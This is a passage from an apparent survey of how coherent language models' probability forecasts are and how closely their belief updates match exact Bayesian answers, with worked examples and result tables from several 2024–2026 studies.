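Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for each unit staked. In the example with 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor stakes half a unit on each event and is sure to gain 0.05. This figure is also the smallest margin within which all the answers can be adjusted to become coherent. Here, lowering each answer by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

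In one example, a model gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise smaller than that, and 81.67% to either. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%, which is 3.34 points too low. A bettor who divides the stake equally between the three events at the model's odds is guaranteed a profit of 0.011. Raising the first two answers by 1.1 points each and lowering the third by the same amount removes the contradiction.

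Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so Mistral's answers would have needed corrections of up to 20 percentage points on average. The researchers told the models to answer to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of profit.

None of the other models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. This ranking may not hold in other conditions. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B as their main model because it had looked especially coherent in earlier trials, and they ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting.

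The wording around the question also mattered. In further tests of GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers added a short note from the user, and most of the seven notes made its answers less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. One of the most harmful notes gave the user's gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". The same note accompanied all 14 questions, including those about an event and its complement, so any forecaster who gave the hunch some weight would give inconsistent answers. But a note saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning also increased incoherence, even though it suggested no probability.

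Giving the model the share of past returns in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself made them much less coherent. This fits the earlier finding that models have trouble counting in long lists. Counting errors that vary between queries would make the answers conflict even if the model applied every rule of probability correctly.

With a fixed stake, a gap of 10 points counts the same anywhere on the scale, whereas with log-odds it counts more near 0% and 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a logarithmic measure, which treats the model's probabilities as prices in a market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event occurs and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The size of the contradiction is the largest total the trader can guarantee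 by moving the prices to a coherent set.

Suppose a model gives 60% to a party winning an election, 50% to a tax cut if the party wins, and 40% to the party winning and cutting taxes. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The trader's best prices are about 0.63, 0.56 and 0.35, which are coherent because the first two multiply to the third before rounding. The bet on a tax cut given a win is void if the party loses. With natural logarithms, the trader earns:

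| Outcome | Win | Tax cut, given a win | Win and tax cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party wins and cuts taxes | 0.045 | 0.104 | −0.138 | 0.011 |
| Party wins, no tax cut | 0.045 | −0.117 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Party loses | −0.072 | void | 0.083 | 0.011 |

The gain is the same in every case. All three prices had to change because the contradiction does not show which of the model's answers was wrong.

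Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the gain is at least 0.01, roughly what a forecaster loses by giving 50% to an event and 60% to its complement. The tax example only just fails. An answer that drifts from 48% to 50% between runs gives a gain of only 0.0004, so a little noise doesn't count as a failure. Gemini's answers of 3% and 10% for the same war, from the start of the first section, would fail with a gain of 0.022.

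The team applied ten rules to questions from prediction websites and to others it generated from news articles. On the website questions, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on complements, 56% of those on paraphrases and 27% of those on events that imply one another. The implication rule is easier to satisfy because it requires only that one probability be no greater than the other.

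### Coherence and accuracy

If more coherent forecasters were also more accurate, researchers could rank forecasters by coherence on questions that will not have an answer for years. Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence and accuracy were linked in models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3.1, using questions whose outcomes were already known. The table shows how strongly the size of a forecaster's contradictions correlated with its Brier score. Higher is worse on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

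| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, as in the tax example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction ("and") | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Disjunction ("or") | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule on conditional probabilities was clearly the most informative of these. Its correlation of 0.92 on the website questions was the highest of ten, so chance probably inflated it, and the 0.71 on the news questions is a more reliable estimate. For the complement rule, the sign of the correlation depended on the set of questions.

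Part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to do better at everything. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined score on the ten rules correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier score.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and Brier score across their 15 models. The models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Profits varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. However, some of the models had training data from after the test dates, and memorizing what the market did on those days could by itself have made them both more accurate and more coherent.

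### Coherent but wrong

One objection to all these tests is that a coherent forecaster can be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It will lose a lot of money even though its probabilities obey every rule.

Coherence checks can also reward evasion. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes both the complement rule and a rewording test. Mohammad and Hasan (2026) describe a related loophole in tests of logical consistency in *Coherence Under Commitment*. Some tests penalise a model only if its scores for a statement and its negation add up to more than 1, so a model that commits to neither gets a perfect result.

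Better tests can close these loopholes, but they can't fully answer the objection. A test that looks only for totals above 100% would miss a model that gives 10% to rain and 10% to no rain, but a bettor could buy contracts on both outcomes for a total of 0.20 and collect 1. The forecaster who always answers 50% fails once a test includes four mutually exclusive ranges, because the answers total 200%. The forecaster who expects a rise of 150% passes no matter how many events the test includes, and only a comparison with actual returns can reveal the error.

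A failed check is much more informative than a passed one because it proves that there is an error. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) shows that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones never increases the total squared error, whichever events occur. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events, exactly one of which must occur, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. The total squared error then falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the first event occurs, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the second does.

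The guarantee applies to the total score, not to the score on each question. If the first event occurs, changing its forecast from 0.6 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse, but the forecast for the other event improves by slightly more. The paper proves that no repair can guarantee a better score on a single question unless the outcome is already known.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, put them to GPT-4o mini and used the answers to correct the original forecast. The corrected forecasts obeyed the rules used in the correction more closely, but they did not reliably obey the other rules better or become more accurate. This may be partly because the method returned only the forecast for the original question, and the guarantee about the total does not apply to a single forecast.

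The closest probabilities that obey the rules can also be implausible. In an election example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives an event a higher probability than a broader event that it implies. The mathematical repair sets both to 45%, as if the narrower event's extra condition were certain to hold. They argue that a better repair would start from the evidence behind the two forecasts, because each may be based on facts missing from the other.

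## Separating wording noise from lasting contradiction

A failed coherence check shows that a model's answers conflict, but the conflict might disappear if the researcher reworded the questions slightly. In October 2026, Potash published a test that separates these conflicts from ones that persist across rewordings.

The test grew out of a proposal for safer AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which describes a Predictor that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The Predictor could estimate the probability of a claim X directly, or it could estimate it given each possible explanation z and average the results, weighted by the probability of each z. By the law of total probability, both methods should give the same number.

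Potash asked whether current models already obey that law without special training. The explanation is latent, meaning the prompt never gives it and the model has to infer it from records.

### Four kinds of hidden cause

The test items come in four families:

- News sources with different track records disagree about a claim, as in the textile-plant example from the first section. The hidden fact is whether one of them is careful or careless.
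- An inspection log describes a faulty pump. The hidden fact is which of three faults it has, and the question is whether it will fail within 30 days.
- A table counts batteries by production line, charging speed and condition after 500 cycles. The question is what share would have stayed in good condition if all of them had charged at one speed.
- Several sources report on the parts of a compound claim. One such claim is that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that this author writes about the Cold War. The hidden fact is either whether the linking part is true (here, that the firm publishes the author) or whether one source is careful.

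The compound claims come from HoVer, a collection of claims that take several facts to verify, and use invented names so that models cannot answer from memory. In the publishing example, the linking part has a probability of 0.487. If it is true, the whole claim has a probability of 0.939, and if it is false, the whole claim is false. The whole claim therefore has an overall probability of about 0.46.

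The battery items need an extra step. In one, 44.2% of 500 batteries came from an older production line and 55.8% from a newer one. With slow charging, 20.4% of the older line's batteries and 78.1% of the newer line's stayed in good condition. If technicians had charged every battery slowly, the share in good condition would have been 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526. Among the batteries they did charge slowly, the share was higher, at 0.598, only because they used slow charging mostly on the newer line.

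The other three families each have two versions. The full version states every probability, so the model can calculate the answer. The qualitative version uses phrases such as "usually" or "rare as a cause", so the model has to choose its own numbers. It can still be coherent if it chooses them consistently.

The model received each question in a separate call with the same records, so it never saw its other answers. A hidden fact with two possible states takes five calls: one for X, one for the probability of each state, and one for X given each state. The three pump faults take seven calls.

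### The residual and its two parts

The decomposition is the total probability of X calculated from the model's own answers, $D=\sum_z \hat P(z)\,\hat P(X\mid z)$. The residual is the gap between the direct answer and D in log-odds:

$$r=\log\frac{\hat P(X)}{1-\hat P(X)}-\log\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

A positive residual means that the direct answer is higher than the decomposition.

Potash gave each model a subset of items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a source being careful, and a probability to the source's claim of 90% if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. Then D = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. For simplicity, suppose D is the same under all three wordings. The table compares two models that differ only in their direct answers.

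| | Direct answers | Residuals | Mean residual | Variance of residuals | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.29, −0.25, 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.29 |

The two models look equally incoherent on the first wording alone. Across the other wordings, A's answers scatter around 0.75, while B's stay above it.

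To get the last column, let $r_{ik}$ be the residual of item i under wording k, and $\bar r_i$ its average over the three wordings. With n items,

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{var}_k(r_{ik}),\qquad \text{persistent residual}=\sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \frac1n\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}\right)}.$$

The rewording noise, $\hat\sigma$, is the typical scatter between wordings. The formula subtracts $\hat\sigma^2/3$ because averaging three independent errors leaves a third of their variance. With a noise of 0.50, a perfectly coherent model would have an average residual of about 0.29 in size by chance, as large as B's. For A, 0.07² − 0.080/3 is negative, so the persistent residual is set to 0. For B, 0.288² − 0.004/3 = 0.082, so the persistent residual is the square root of this, 0.29.

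Three answers to one question are far too few. A's average of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.16, so a lasting residual of 0.3 could easily go undetected. The actual estimate therefore pools 83 instances from 57 items, where an instance is one item with one hidden fact. Squaring the averages before adding them also keeps positive and negative residuals on different items from cancelling.

Rewording noise in this sense includes ordinary randomness in the model's answers, because each wording went to the model only once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats wording and randomness as separate sources of variance. Repeating one prompt averages out the randomness but not the effect of its wording.

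Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models to rate moral choices in 24 equivalent forms and repeated each form. After subtracting the random variation within each form, the ratings still differed between forms by a typical 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wording can therefore affect ratings beyond random variation, although these forms also changed the rating scale and the direction of its labels, which is a much bigger change than a new opening phrase.

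A contradiction counted as persistent may still depend on wording, because all three wordings told the model to suppose that it had learned the hidden fact "from a completely reliable check". If this phrase makes a model overreact, a different phrase might remove the contradiction.

### Results for seven models

Both residuals and the noise are in log-odds, and the brackets give 95% intervals. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

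| Model | Reasoning effort | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | high | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] |
| Grok 4.7 | low | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] |
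| GLM 5.3 | high | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] |

The mean residual uses the first wording of each of the 90 hidden-cause items that every model answered. The last two columns use the 83 repeated instances, which come disproportionately from the harder families. These columns also give more weight to large gaps. The numbers can therefore be compared down a column but not across a row.

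GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its decompositions by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, was 6.1 points. Sol and Opus were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the data don't show which of the two is more coherent.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice GLM's. Potash concludes that GLM's contradictions are mostly instability, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's judgments really are inconsistent. That is the best reading of the estimates, but the two intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, so the evidence that Gemini has more persistent incoherence than GLM is weak, although the evidence that it has some is good.

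The intervals also explain why GPT-6.1 Sol has detectable persistent incoherence and Opus does not, even though GPT-6.1 Sol has the lower mean residual. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers vary so little that even a small lasting contradiction is detectable, whereas noise could hide the same contradiction in Opus. For all seven models, the noise is larger than the persistent incoherence.

Most of the persistent incoherence varied in direction from item to item, so shifting a model's direct answers by a fixed amount would not correct it. The small overall leans also differed between models. Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 higher than its decompositions on average, and Gemini's were 0.11 lower. On the compound claims, Haiku's lean resembles the human tendency to overrate conjunctions, but Gemini's is in the opposite direction.

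### Calculations and judgments

The size of the contradictions depended heavily on the type of item. The table gives the mean size of the residual for five of the models.

| Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, full | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News sources, full | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| Batteries | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
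| Pump, qualitative | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.110 |
| News sources, qualitative | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.261 | 0.336 | 0.382 |
| Compound claims, full | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.376 |
| Compound claims, qualitative | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.798 |

The first three rows rest on only five items each, but they agree with the exercises discussed earlier in showing that current models can do the arithmetic. Vague wording causes some of the incoherence, since residuals rise in every family when phrases replace numbers. But it isn't the only cause, because Haiku was less coherent on compound claims with every probability given than on pumps described in words. This is probably because a compound claim requires combining reports on several linked statements.

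GLM's 0.047 on the batteries comes from a single answer. When asked what share would stay in good condition if every battery charged fast, GLM gave 0.375, which is the share among the batteries that did charge fast. Its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.275. DeepSeek made the same mistake about slow charging on this item.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used the fewest reasoning tokens, about 400 and 500 per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900 and ranked third in coherence. The models also differed in other ways, including effort settings, because GLM and DeepSeek offer no medium setting and Grok ran at low to save money. To separate reasoning length from these differences, Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within each model. Wordings that produced more reasoning were about as coherent as the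 others, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. Every model reasoned before answering, so this finding does not conflict with the large gains from switching reasoning on.

### Contradictions as a warning of error

Each item has an exact answer, so accuracy can also be measured, and incoherent answers tended to be inaccurate. Within each model, the rank correlation between residual size and the direct answer's error ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus had only four, so their ratios are unreliable.

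Part of this correlation is mechanical, because a direct answer and a decomposition that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Even if their errors were unrelated, normally distributed and equal in size, the rank correlation would be about 0.35. Mixing easy and hard items raises it further, because a model that solves an easy item exactly has no error and no residual. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that incoherence reflects anything deeper about a model, though a large residual is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

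The warning does not show which of the two answers to trust. When the residual was above 0.5, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all instances, it was closer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports the opposite pattern in a different setting. It compared models' estimates for a whole population with totals rebuilt from their subgroup estimates, and the rebuilt totals often matched human data better. One possible reason for the difference is that a model may have learned a good deal about particular groups of people, whereas Potash's hidden facts are invented, so the model has to infer their probabilities and any errors carry over into the total.

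### Why forecasts still contradict one another

GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus were nearly coherent across separate calls, but in most tests by Filbry and colleagues, forecasts from separate conversations broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios. Three differences between the studies help explain the discrepancy.

The most important difference is probably the information in the prompt. Each of Potash's calls repeats the same records, and in the full versions those records determine the answer. Calls that answer correctly will therefore agree, even though none of them sees another's output. A question about the next US president comes with no records, so the model has to work out each time which considerations matter and how much weight to give them. The result may differ depending on whether the question is about a Democrat or a non-Democrat.

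Shared data alone does not make forecasts consistent, however. Andrews and Sarkar included the same 60 daily returns in every query about a stock, and the forecasts still conflicted. Past returns do not determine the probability of tomorrow's, so each query left room for judgment. Adding a news headline about the company made the forecasts even less coherent, which fits this explanation, as does the rise in residuals on qualitative items.

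The scoring also differed, in that every deviation in the forecasts counted as a violation. By that rule, GPT-6.1 Sol would fail on at least half of the items, since its median gap was 0.3 percentage points. But the difference in scoring doesn't explain a pair of answers that add up to 123%.

Finally, the three models that Filbry and colleagues tested are all older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5.

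Noise explains only part of the conflict between forecasts. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten independent runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster. If random variation were the only cause of the contradictions, averaging should have shrunk them by about two thirds or more, but violations of the rule that probabilities sum to 1 fell by 42%, and violations of the nesting rule fell by 53%.

None of these studies gave the same model the same questions with and without a full set of records, which would test the explanation directly. Potash's study is also small and has a single author, though the code and data are public. Its result for the two leading models applies to short, self-contained problems and does not establish that either model would be coherent about elections or wars.

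## Belief updating compared with the exact Bayesian answer

Each question in Potash's test came with all its evidence at once. Doctors and scientists usually get evidence a piece at a time and have to revise their beliefs after each piece. To study this kind of updating, researchers give a model evidence from a process whose rules they control, so they can calculate the correct posterior at each step and compare the model's belief with it.

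### Learning a coin's bias

The simplest such process is a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads. Suppose that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). A particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, so by Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the same expression. The probability of heads on the next flip is the average of θ under that posterior:

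$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}=\frac{(k+1)!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+2)!}{k!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+1)!}=\frac{1+k}{2+n}.$$

The first step uses the standard result $\int_0^1\theta^a(1-\theta)^b\,d\theta=a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the estimate is 8/12, or 0.667. This is slightly below the observed 0.7 because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra flips, one heads and one tails. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the estimate is 0.696.

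Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They prompted the models with sentences like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word, so the models could not reason before answering. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the estimates a good deal, though even 100 did not remove the error.

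Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error comes from bad priors. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, likewise attribute most prediction errors to a wrong model of the situation rather than to faulty updating.

One of Gupta and colleagues' own measurements casts doubt on this. They showed the models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with 75% heads and the rest from one with 25%, and fitted a version of Bayes' rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary updating has γ = 1. The best fits ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B. In the long run the discounted counts total 1/(1 − γ), about 1.4 flips for Gemma and 11 for Mistral. With memories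 this short, the prior has almost no influence after 50 flips, so it can't explain errors that remain after 100. Some forgetting is reasonable when a coin might change, as this one did, but a memory of 1.4 flips makes the estimate jump with nearly every result.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment as a conversation in *BayesBench*. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, none with a reasoning mode. Each model received 100 flips, one per message, and at each check the prompt also gave the totals so far. The small models often updated too little and stayed near 50%, while the large ones often updated too much and moved towards 0% or 100%, even when the exact estimate was far from either.

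Part of the error comes from how the coin flips are divided into messages. Averaged over three coins, Qwen2.5 3B's estimates were 26 percentage points from the exact ones with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all the flips in a single message.

The way the question was asked may also explain some of the large models' overconfidence. The prompt said "Predict the next flip" and allowed only the answers A and B. The researchers took the probability of the letter for heads as the model's estimate, swapping the letters to cancel any preference for one of them. As in the horse-race example, a forecaster who must name one outcome will always name the most likely one, so a model could put 95% on "heads" for a coin it correctly judges to land heads 70% of the time. The experiment shows that the answers depart from the Bayesian estimate, but it is weaker evidence that large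 models misjudge the coin.

### How much evidence an estimate is worth

The same new evidence should change two equal estimates by different amounts if one is based on more data. One head in 2 flips and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 50%. Another head should raise the first to 3/5, or 60%, and the second only to 22/43, or 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this difference in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They call the number of flips that a belief is worth its weight. To find it, they gave a model some evidence with a share π of heads, added m new flips with a share κ of heads, and fitted the resulting estimates with

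$$p=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad \text{weight}=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

Here a is the influence of the old evidence and S is the influence of the new evidence. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior and sees 64 flips and then 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so the weight is 64, which correctly matches the number of earlier flips.

A Bayesian would update equally on the same 64 flips whether they were listed in order or summarised as totals, but the models did not. When the flips were listed, the models updated as much as a Bayesian would after 20 to 53 flips, depending on the model. With totals, the range was 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first reasoned and wrote the counts into the context, the range was 58 to 67 for both formats, but they then relied on the written count even when it was wrong.

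These experiments also help explain why a stated bias had so little effect on the models tested by Gupta and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next-word probability of heads followed an observed sequence fairly well, with a slope of 0.74 (1 would be perfect), but hardly responded to a rate reported by a source, with a slope of 0.01. The three smallest models showed the opposite pattern when Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. Stated information strongly affected the answer, while the slope for the sequence was between 0.02 and 0.32. A researcher who used only one of the two questions would reach the wrong conclusion about which information affected the model.

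### From a hidden type to a prediction

BayesBench tests whether a model can infer a person's taste in films and predict their ratings, as a film service does. It uses four types of viewer derived from real film ratings. The model is given each type's average ratings for 50 films, then a new user's ratings of those films one by one. It has to say which type the user is and how the user would rate another film. The films have labels instead of titles, so the model can't use what it knows about them. By the law of total probability, the exact prediction is an average of the four types' rating distributions, weighted by the probability that the user belongs to each type.

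The table gives the average total variation distance between each model's probabilities and the exact ones (lower is better).

| Model | User's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Larger models were better at recognising the type but, by this measure, mostly worse at predicting the rating. The rank correlation between the two columns was −0.79. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden structure but do not reliably use it.

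The design exaggerates this gap in two ways. First, the model again had to choose a single letter, this time for a number of stars. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%. A model that puts everything on four stars, the most likely rating, has a distance of 0.60, while a model that uses no information and gives each rating 20% has a distance of only 0.25. Second, the exact calculation used each type's ratings of the target film, which the researchers left out of the prompt so that the model couldn't look up the answer. Even a model that identified the type with certainty could not have matched the exact prediction without those ratings.

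Stating the inferred type in the prompt modestly improved some models' rating predictions, which suggests that they had not fully used that information before.

BayesBench has two more environments, but neither has an exact posterior. In medical triage, some simulated patients exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the patient's correct reporting style, but their errors in judging urgency stayed about the same. The other environment uses disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Models gave the poster more benefit of the doubt when they talked to a simulated version of the poster than when they only read the same facts.

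### Recommending flights

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the same pair of skills with a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learns which one the traveller chose. There are 624 possible travellers, each with different preferences. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

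The comparison is a Bayesian program that gives all 624 travellers equal probability at the start and applies Bayes' rule to every choice. Its score is the best that any assistant could expect. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
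| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The people saw only 48 of the 624 travellers, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Most models improved little after the first round. Llama 3 70B improved by 13 points, more than the people did, but its final score only matched the Bayesian program's initial score.

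Qiu and colleagues then looked for an easy remedy, using Gemma 2 9B. Asking it to think step by step did not help, and neither did 30 rounds instead of five. They even put the Bayesian program's conclusions about the traveller into the prompt. Gemma's recommendations stayed at 38%. But when the researchers asked Gemma to rate the traveller's preferences and had a program choose flights from those ratings, accuracy was 62%. Gemma could report the preferences and still failed to apply them. This is better evidence of a gap between belief and prediction than the film ratings are, because here the prompt contained what the model needed. (Training on the Bayesian program's answers narrows the gap, as a later section explains.)

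The program has an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because its prior exactly matches the simulated travellers' preferences. These travellers are as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one, so a model that expects people to like low prices starts at a disadvantage. When real people played the travellers, the untrained models did well from the first round, probably because their expectations fit real people better. The models still did not improve in later rounds, so an unsuitable prior explains some of the low scores but not the lack of learning.

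### Comparisons with people

Psychologists and economists have long used containers of coloured balls to test how people update their beliefs. Suppose two thirds of the balls in cage A are red and half of those in cage B. A die roll selects cage A with probability 1/3, and someone draws six balls from the selected cage, returning each one before the next draw. Four are red. The sample matches cage A's proportions, and the likelihood ratio favours A by 1.4 to 1. But the prior odds are 2 to 1 against A, so its posterior probability is 41% and B is the better guess.

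Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave problems of this type to several generations of ChatGPT and reanalysed people's answers from earlier experiments. They measured efficiency as the chance of choosing the right cage divided by the best possible chance. People were more than 96% efficient. In two experiments, GPT-3.5 was 12% and 22% less efficient than people, GPT-4 was about as efficient as people, and GPT-4o was 1% and 3.5% more efficient. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 was close to 100% efficient in a limited test.

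These models wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers could see how the errors changed. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior. GPT-4 usually used Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o mostly got the calculation right too. However, a model can be highly efficient with only rough probabilities, because a wrong choice lowers efficiency only slightly when the posterior is near 50%.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, let the player choose which evidence to collect. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three are red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the unusual button. Each red multiplies the odds that the pressed button, rather than any given other button, is the unusual one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each green multiplies those odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one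 green outweighs two reds.

The 50 human participants succeeded about 61% of the time on average, and GPT-5 mini, the best model, did about as well. The top quarter of the participants were about 7 points better. To find out why players lost games, the researchers kept each player's button presses but replaced the final answer with the one that Bayes' rule recommends. Any remaining shortfall came from poor choices of button. Extended reasoning made the models much better at interpreting the results but only slightly better at choosing buttons. Some models matched or beat people at interpretation, but skilled human players were still clearly better at gathering evidence.

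Guiomar and colleagues also estimated how each player weighs old evidence against new. Their memory parameter β is similar to the discount factor in the coin experiments. It is zero if every result counts fully, positive if the player gives early results too little weight, and negative if it gives them too much. The best models had a β close to zero, and more reasoning moved most of the others towards it. Longer games provided more evidence, but only reasoning models won more often in them.

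A model without a reasoning mode did worse in a poker study. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama 3.1 70B what cards its opponent might hold and compared 1,084 of its answers with exact calculations. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%, a severe case of base-rate neglect. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (correlation 0.06), so shrinking every update would not correct them.

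### 20 Questions and ProteinWorld

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues ran the most direct test of reasoning mode, comparing the same models with the mode on and off in two games. In 20 Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. In ProteinWorld, it runs experiments to find out which class an invented protein belongs to.

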